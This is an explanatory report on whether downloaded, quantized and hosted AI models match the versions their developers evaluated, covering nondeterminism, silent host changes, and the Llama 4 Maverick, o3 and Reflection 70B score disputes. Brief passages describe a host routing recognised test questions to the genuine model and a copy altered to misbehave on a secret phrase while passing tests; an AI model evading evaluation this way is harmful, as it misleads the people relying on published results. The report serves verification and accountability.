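# Confirming that released and hosted AI models match the versions their developers evaluated

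## What does it mean for a model to match the one that was evaluated?

Developers of large language models publish mathematics or coding scores with each release, and often the rate at which the model refused dangerous requests. Those results come from one version of the model, run in one particular way. Other people then use the model through files they download, compressed copies that volunteers make from those files, or companies that run it for a fee. The model they use can differ from the one the developer tested. A hospital that picks a model for its published accuracy, or a regulator that relies on a published refusal rate, needs to know whether the two are the same.

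That depends on what counts as "the model". At its core are the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that the developer stores in files. A checkpoint is the weights as saved at one moment of training, and so one exact version. Weights produce no text by themselves. A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a conversation, a chat template adds markers showing where each turn begins and ends, and sets out any tools the model may call, such as a web search. Whoever runs the model usually puts a system prompt, a standing instruction, ahead of the user's words. From all this the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token with probability

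$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at temperature 0 ("greedy decoding") the software simply takes that token. Temperature and similar parameters make up the sampling settings. Some services also return logprobs, the logarithms of these probabilities at $T = 1$: a token with a 50% chance has a logprob of about −0.69.

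The evaluated model, then, is a checkpoint together with the settings and safeguards that were around it when the developer took its measurements.

### Five stages from test to user

Take an invented model, Heron, with 70 billion weights that anyone may download.

The first stage is the checkpoint that the developer tests. Heron's developer runs it on in-house software at a chosen temperature, with a system prompt and a filter for dangerous requests. If training continues after the test, the scores are for an older checkpoint than the one released. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct the rest of the set-up. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counts 200 inference engines, the programs that run a trained model. Its survey of 35,000 machine-learning publications found that they rarely name the engine used.

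The announced model is a name beside a table of scores. A name like "Heron" might cover two sizes and a variant tuned for chat, and the best score might belong to a variant the public never receives, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 in 2025.

The third stage is the published files: weights, tokenizer, chat template and default settings. They typically don't include the filter from the first stage. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, lets a downloader check that two copies are identical, and model signing adds the publisher's cryptographic signature over the hashes. Publishers also revise files after release. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of a widely used inference engine, describes how an engineer traced failures in Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to its chat template. Moonshot's team then changed the template in the public repository,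 so copies downloaded before and after the change contain different files even though both are called "Kimi K2".

Quantized copies come fourth. Heron fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and at 4 bits the total falls to roughly 35 gigabytes plus some overhead. In the common GGUF format, the quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a small whole number that, multiplied by the scale, approximates the original value. The person who does this is usually neither the developer nor the user. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists what goes into such a copy besides the weights: the recipe (which parts get how many bits), calibration statistics that identify which weights matter most, the tokenizer and template, and the machine and compiler that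 built the program. The same recipe can yield different bytes on another platform, because tiny differences in arithmetic can change the chosen scales. One compiler setting removed the discrepancy on every platform Liu and Tsai tested and raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.06%, but the standard tool does not use it by default.

The last item is the hosted endpoint, the address at which a host serves one named model. A host is a company that runs models and sells access to them. Few users can run a large model themselves, so people send requests to a host's endpoint instead. The official guide for Kimi K2, for example, gives 16 data-centre GPUs as the smallest unit for serving it with long inputs (Wu, Ying and colleagues, *Ventor-QTest*, 2026). The host picks the engine, the hardware, the template and the default settings, and may load a quantized copy. It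 can change any of these without telling anyone, which is called a silent change. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), Moonshot calls open-sourcing a model "only half the battle", with the other half being making it run correctly elsewhere.

The developer's own endpoint can differ from the published files too. According to the vLLM post, Moonshot's service cleans up the record of earlier tool calls before passing it to the model, and its Enforcer component stops the model from calling tools not included in the request. The engineer had neither of these features when running the downloaded files.

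### Three senses of "match"

In the strictest sense, two models match if their files contain the same bytes, which can be checked by comparing hashes. In a second, behavioural sense, they match if, for any prompt, one is exactly as likely as the other to give any particular answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for services that outsiders can only query. In the third and loosest sense, they match if they get the same results on the tests that matter to the person asking.

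Two models can get the same test score and still behave differently. For example, each could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but fail on a different 20. Pape and colleagues found such differences when they ran one small reasoning model on two engines. Its answers differed on more than 360 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but the drop in its score accounts for only about 219 of those differences. The other 140 or so cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Tests also don't show how a model responds to prompts they leave out, so a copy of Heron that someone had altered to misbehave on a secret phrase could pass them all.

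Models that behave the same don't necessarily have the same bytes, either. Saving Heron's weights in another file format changes the hash but not the model's behaviour. Swapping two units within a layer, together with their connections, reorders the weights but leaves the function they compute unchanged, apart from rounding.

Conversely, models that behave the same way will get the same results on average, provided the tester asks the same questions in the same way. Identical files do not guarantee identical behaviour, because behaviour also depends on how the files are run, which a hash does not cover. In the Kimi K2 case, vLLM was dropping the marker that tells the model its turn has begun. The engineer's first run produced 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Applying the template by hand, outside vLLM, fixed most of the failures with the same files, and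 the count rose to about 1,000 after all the fixes to the template and software. A template can also change behaviour when nothing is broken. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that models asked for a metaphor about time mostly offered a river or a weaver with the usual chat template, but gave more varied answers without it, including mirrors, architects and currencies.

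Two products with the same weights can perform differently because of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations. When Anthropic launched the first version of the pair in June 2026, classifiers passed flagged Fable requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that it told users each time. Such rerouting affects benchmark scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that in Anthropic's table for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and that the safeguards caused the gap on tasks that did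 not involve cybersecurity.

Checking for a match in the second sense takes statistics, since nobody can try every prompt. A tester collects answers from the endpoint and from a reference, which is a trusted copy or service, and tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Such a test has a false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a host serving the right model, and a power, the probability that it flags a host serving the wrong one. Neither figure means much without the other, since a test that flags every host has 100% power. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking 100 honest endpoints every hour produces, on average, one false accusation an hour.

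### What a host claims when it names a model

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, write out the claim behind a model's name as five parts:

$$C = (m, \nu, q, \phi, \mathcal{E})$$

Here $m$ is the model family, $\nu$ the version or checkpoint, $q$ the numerical precision (including any quantization), $\phi$ the sampling and serving settings, and $\mathcal{E}$ the behaviour of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. A host's full claim might be that it serves the March release of Heron at 8 bits, with a default temperature of 0.6 and tool calls in the developer's format. Most hosts show their customers far less than that. For a safety result, the list must also include the safeguards, unless one stretches $\phi$ or $\mathcal{E}$ to cover them.

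A test on text can show that an endpoint's behaviour is inconsistent with $C$, but Wu and colleagues stress that it cannot prove which part changed or whether the change was deliberate. For example, if Heron gets worse at long calculations on some host, the cause could be a 4-bit copy, an older checkpoint, a different temperature or a bug in the engine.

The possible explanations for a mismatch vary in how much the host is to blame. An honest host may run the right weights on an engine that handles tokens or rounding slightly differently. Another may quantize the model without saying so, or run a mixed pool of machines, a few of which produce outputs that are far off. A host may also answer some or all requests with a different model, and the replies may still carry the requested name because the host writes that field itself. In the most adversarial case, the host tries to recognise test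 questions, sends those to the genuine model and answers everything else with a cheaper one.

### Why the same weights can give different text

Even at temperature 0, a correct host generally does not return the same text every time for the same prompt, because of rounding. This makes it harder to tell whether a hosted model matches the one that was evaluated.

Computers keep a fixed number of digits for each number. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition can therefore change the answer, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

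Sources disagree about why the order of additions varies from one request to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes that explanation and rejects it for the computations that generate text. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU a thousand times gives identical bits each time. The order varies because GPU routines split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size in turn depends on how many other customers are sending requests. The server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but each user sees only their own.

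Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42, using code that the company had not tried hard to optimise.

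A split like this happens only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two texts then continue differently. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Doing the arithmetic at 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of the variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy for differences between GPU models. Fixing the order of addition gave bit-for-bit identical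 results from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA hardware.

The choice of engine can matter more than any of these factors. Pape and colleagues kept the weights, template, GPU and greedy decoding the same, processed one request at a time, and still found gaps of up to 16.6 percentage points between engines. They trace these gaps partly to numerical drift and partly to the engines' default logit adjustments, which an operator can correct. Changing only the engine also shifted the same reasoning model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points, so a published refusal rate can depend on the engine too. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, also found that changing the engine can significantly alter scores under greedy decoding, more so on factual questions than on tests of social bias.

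This means that a checker can't simply compare a host's text with a stored correct answer. The most common of the 80 Feynman answers appeared 78 times in 1,000, so requiring an exact match to it would have rejected 922 answers from the right model, a false-alarm rate of 92%. Logprobs also vary. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the returned values fluctuated around their averages. They therefore treat each logprob as a sample from a distribution and compare averages over many requests.

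## When have developers announced scores from a model they did not release?

A model's score can change with the engine or rounding even when its weights stay the same. But sometimes a result is disappointing simply because the developer measured one checkpoint and released another. The best-documented case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced the Llama 4 family on 5 April 2025 and offered two of its models, Scout and the larger Maverick, for download the same day. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praises Maverick's performance for its cost and, in the same sentence, mentions "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

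LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, runs a public leaderboard then known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores. On the customary scale,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

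so a model that leads by 100 points wins about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. The score measures which answers visitors like, whether or not those answers are correct.

The programmer Simon Willison reported in a blog post, *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 points on the LMArena leaderboard, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He later added a correction saying that he had missed the word "experimental" and that the model on the leaderboard was not the Maverick that Meta had released. *Llama 4*, a post on the machine-learning blog Interconnects, mentions many comments from users that the model behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended.

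On 7 April Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the mixed reports to hosts that were still setting up the models. He was probably partly right. When Willison asked Scout to summarise a discussion, he got 20,000 tokens of looping nonsense through one service and a short but usable summary through another. But a badly configured host could not explain the gap with LMArena, because visitors there had been voting on a different model.

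LMArena responded on 8 April by releasing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. Its statement, reproduced by Willison, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). A reader quoted on the blog TheZvi complained that nearly all the answers opened by praising the question. When LMArena applied its "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth.

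LMArena also added the downloadable Maverick to its leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April. The same voting system had ranked the experimental version second. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the downloadable version's exact position, because many models had nearly equal scores and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Meta's defence was that it had hidden nothing. Both its post and the model's label on LMArena included the word "experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accepts this and adds that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. It also points out that Meta gave no indication that the results did not apply to the freely available model. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AINews, called the variant "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Al-Dahle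 separately denied the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that."

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, spoke to the Financial Times in January 2026, as he was leaving the company. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account goes further than Meta's explanation, which covered a single leaderboard. If it is accurate, no single model produced all the scores in the announcement. It doesn't support the accusation about training on test sets.

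### Why a leaderboard rewards private variants

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models that differ slightly in their final training. Arena lets developers test such unreleased models on its visitors under code names. In April 2024, for example, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, and Willison records that an error message later showed it was OpenAI's. A developer who tests many variants and announces only the best can report a higher score, partly because some variants please voters more and partly because some receive more favorable votes by chance.

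Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, with a sample of battles scraped from the site in early 2025 to find code-named models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, or 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 over the three months they sampled. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard.

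Their statistical argument is short. Suppose a developer submits $N$ variants and Arena estimates their scores as $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$. If the estimates vary at all, then for any $N \geq 2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

The best score from several tries is higher, on average, than the score from a single try. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of two exceeds the mean by about $0.56\sigma$ on average, the best of 10 by about $1.54\sigma$ and the best of 27 by about $2\sigma$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes an unbiased sample of results, which is no longer true when a developer discards the losing variants.

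Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena disputed much of this in a reply to the study. It said that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their scores had overlapping confidence intervals. This is correct, as the gap was 17 points and each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. The experiment was meant to show such noise, because a developer who is allowed to keep the higher score and drop the lower one gains from it. The scores of the two 32B versions differ by more than noise would usually produce, which suggests that voters did prefer one of them.

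The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. A simulation by Singh and colleagues gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10. Arena objected that such figures depend on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Under the bell-curve assumption, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread ($\sigma$) of about 27, while 11 points from 50 implies about 5. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much the variants differ. Arena estimated only the gain from luck, whereas the simulated variants also seem to differ in quality, and a gain from quality persists as new votes arrive. Arena wrote that "A good benchmark should help people find the best model" and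 regards finding the best variant as a benefit of its service.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts whose results closely track the leaderboard. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when its training mix contained no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that a developer can raise a score of this kind without making the model much better at anything else.

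Fresh votes could not have corrected Maverick's score, though, because they would have gone to the experimental model. Arena said in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models. It had said on X that it published a score only for "the model they release publicly". Willison quoted this answer and thought it ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the winner. The Maverick entry did not fit Arena's description either, because Meta had released the files for a different model.

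Arena has since changed its rules. The old *Chatbot Arena Policy* required listed models to be public but did not require a developer to confirm that the tested and released versions were the same. The version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does so for models that appear on the leaderboard ahead of their official release:

- The developer must confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it intends to release.
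- It must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score.
- If Arena determines that the released model differs, it removes the entry until it can evaluate the model again.

Under the policy, scores based on votes from before a model's release are preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several variants in private. The policy gives no method for telling whether two versions differ, so that judgment depends largely on what the developer says. A developer can also choose the system prompt for its public model, and a user who calls the same model without that prompt may get different answers.

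### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, about four months before releasing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results from advance testing by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation ran o3 on 100 non-public puzzles at two levels of computing power. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the computation. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, respectively. ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and that ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

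When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the model was different from the one tested in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI described. The released model could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use but had not trained it directly on the ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI did not offer the level of computation used in the December test.

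On the same set of 100 puzzles, the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned no answer for seven puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong, so it could have scored 60% at best. At the high setting it answered only 37 puzzles and got about 30 of them (82%) right, so its full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard and noted that the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. The low and medium scores are well below those of the December model, but too much changed at once to say how much of the drop came from the weights, the computation or the training puzzles.

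A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% in December, when no other model had passed 2%, according to The Decoder. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result for the released model, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports as closer to 10%.

Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and make several attempts), more computation per problem, or a different set of problems, perhaps an earlier set of 180, while Epoch used a later set of 290. The change of problems probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved about 29. If the later set contains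 the earlier one, o3 solved at most about 29 of the original 180, or 16%.

OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, and the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Dataconomy. A careful reader in December could therefore have known that the headline number needed unusual amounts of computation, but not that the model would change before release.

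Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath, but it still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns the problems and can see the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch holds back. Under their agreement, Epoch could not disclose the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3.

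### Reflection 70B

The developers of Llama 4 and o3 eventually acknowledged that their announced scores came from a different model than the one they released. Outsiders never established which model, if any, produced the scores announced for Reflection 70B.

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the startup OthersideAI, announced what he called the world's top open-source model. He said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained on synthetic data from another company, Glaive, to notice and correct its own mistakes. The weights were available for download. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that within days the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B.

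Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and the public files were a mixture of several models. He gave a few testers access to a private endpoint. Artificial Analysis got better results there but could not confirm which model the endpoint was running. A second upload again performed much worse than the private endpoint. Users also found signs that a Reflection endpoint was sometimes passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

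In early October Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem along with the weights, training data and evaluation code. He denied using Claude and blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service, for inflating some scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the original and corrected figures:

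| Test | Announced in September | Corrected in October |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |

A bug of this sort could explain why the mathematics scores fell, but not why the first downloads did worse than plain Llama, since Artificial Analysis ran its own tests. Explaining that requires the faulty upload or some other difference between the files and the model behind the endpoint. Critics quoted by VentureBeat were not satisfied. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, pointed out that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores when at least four had changed. A Reddit user said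 a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the story. Even a perfect reproduction with the October files would not show which model had been running in September.

Shumer admitted that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". He later retrained it with Glaive's data and scripts and got far lower scores than he had announced, according to Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, an automated summary of his video about the affair. According to the same summary, he had relied on Chaudhary's benchmarks without checking them himself.

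### Cases from 2026

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 led to a smaller dispute of the same kind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it was looking into restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that it does not offer to Sol customers. An inflated score for the older model would do little to help OpenAI sell Astra, however.

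OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". It also stated in its post that scores are the maximum at any level of effort. The scaffold, or harness, can change a score by much more than a few points. ARC Prize measured Astra at 99.9% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness and at 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI's announcement gave 99.99%. A customer who runs Astra without such a harness should expect a score nearer 63%, even with the exact weights that OpenAI tested.

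Other companies also leave out these details. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling. Marie was writing about the same week's releases from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro debuted in fourth place on a leading index of model capabilities, but the company did not publish its weights at the time. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) cites a calculation that the model would have cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 if its weights had been public. There was no second model to compare, so this is not a mismatch. The score is for the model Moonshot was serving at the time, so someone will have to test any weights the company later publishes under that name.

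### How the cases compare

Epoch AI ran GPQA, a well-known test, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its results with the developers' scores. Most agreed closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

| Case | What the developer disclosed at first | Access to the tested version | How the mismatch came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | The words "experimental chat version" | Votes and chats on LMArena, no files | Users noticed different behaviour and reread Meta's post; LMArena tested the released model |
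| o3 | High computation and training on ARC puzzles, but no sign that the model would change | ARC Prize tested it before release | OpenAI confirmed it; ARC Prize and Epoch tested the released model |
| Reflection 70B | Nothing | A private endpoint for a few testers, with no proof of what it ran | Outsiders ran the published files |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | A general note that scores are the maximum at any effort | None at that reasoning level | A reporter compared archived pages; OpenAI explained the figure |

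Meta's disclosure was accurate, but an experienced observer still overlooked it on the first day. Readers would have been much less likely to miss a plain statement that the downloadable Maverick was a different model, with that model's score listed beside the 1417.

How fast outsiders could check a score depended mostly on whether the weights were published. Artificial Analysis contradicted Reflection's scores within five days of the launch, and the released Maverick was ranked separately on the leaderboard within a week. For o3, the public waited about four months for a product to test. Even then, the evidence that the weights had changed was OpenAI's own statement. The lower scores were consistent with that statement, but also with the December model running with less computation.

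## Do safety reports say which version was tested?

A customer who doubts a published coding score can often rerun the test. Safety results are harder to repeat because developers keep many of the questions private and run some tests on versions of the model that nobody outside the company can obtain. Readers therefore depend on the developer's own account of what it tested, which usually appears with the safety results in a model card or system card. A system card also covers the filters, monitoring and standing instructions that the company puts around the model in its own products. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it chose the term "model card" because other people would build the systems around these two open-weight models.

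### How developers identify what they tested

OpenAI was unusually explicit about versions in its December 2024 system card for o1, its first full reasoning model. Under "Scope of testing", the card lists two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". Outsiders cannot look up these internal labels, but they can see that the results come from two versions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, compares R1 with a version of o1 dated 17 December, 12 days after the release date in OpenAI's label. The dates alone do not show whether the weights changed in between. The paper gives dates for OpenAI's models but not for its own, which it calls "DeepSeek-R1". DeepSeek later released another checkpoint, R1-0528, which OpenAI compared with gpt-oss.

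For gpt-oss, OpenAI gives the number of weights (116.8 billion in the larger model), the size of the checkpoint (60.8 GiB), the precision and the tokenizer. A downloader can compare these with the files and would notice a copy saved at a different precision. But a retrained version of the same shape would have the same size and would pass. OpenAI also reports scores at each reasoning level, which matters because the same weights can score very differently. Without tools, the larger model got 56.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the low level and 95.8% at the high level.

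Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a general rule instead of labels. Unless a section specifies otherwise, its results come from "the final snapshots" (checkpoints) of the two products. Anthropic also says it will state which product each section evaluated, since the two share weights but not safeguards. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and none in another, so readers cannot be sure what was switched off in the Mythos tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the introductory section of this card and that of the next, from November.

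Two names for one set of weights are easy to mix up. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level reported for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated change log. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch, so two cards can give different scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and both be right. OpenAI says that one test, by the security company Gray Swan, used Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", but doesn't explain there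 how this checkpoint differs from the one used in other tests.

None of these descriptions of the tested model includes a hash.

| Model and date of report | Label for the tested checkpoint | Date of the tested checkpoint | Other versions or set-ups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Two internal labels | 5 December, in one label | A near-final checkpoint |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Model name only | None, though rivals' models have dates | The same model with and without the hosted filter |
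| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Model name, with size and precision | None | Unreleased versions retrained for misuse |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | "Final snapshots" | None | A helpful-only version; various iterations for outside testers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Model name; "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" for one test | None, but corrections have dates | Many tests without the service's safeguards |

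### Why developers test versions they do not release

Testing takes time, and developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch. If testers find a problem, the developer trains the model further to fix it, which produces a checkpoint the testers have not seen. The developer can avoid this only by freezing the model and delaying the launch until every test is finished.

Outside testers have even less time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release, according to a copy of METR's page kept by Longterm Wiki. Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although the model launched on 13 May. miclchen gives these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and warns that testers' checkpoints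 could differ meaningfully from the public model. Testers who get access a week before launch may also have less than a week to work.

Developers have to run some tests early because the risk starts before launch. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use models like Astra, so its first results come from a version that predates the public release.

In other cases, developers test a different version on purpose. A model may refuse to explain how to make a pathogen even though it could, so developers measure the ability with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. In a test of running influence campaigns, Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Anthropic's outside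 evaluators may receive a model with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

Not every developer says which version it tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table by an advocacy group, lists two developers that tested helpful-only models and two that did not mention such a version. Others reported no tests of dangerous capabilities.

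OpenAI also tested retrained versions of gpt-oss, because anyone can retrain downloaded weights. It rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version on web browsing and expert biology data and another on hacking challenges. It concluded that neither reached its "High" risk level. OpenAI kept both versions private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same weights, although they could make similar versions from the released weights.

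### Do results from an early snapshot carry over?

OpenAI argued in the o1 system card that its earlier test results still applied to the released model, because the base model had not changed since a near-final checkpoint and later training had brought only incremental improvements in following formats and instructions. It added that exact figures for the model in production "may vary slightly" with the final parameters, the system prompt and other factors.

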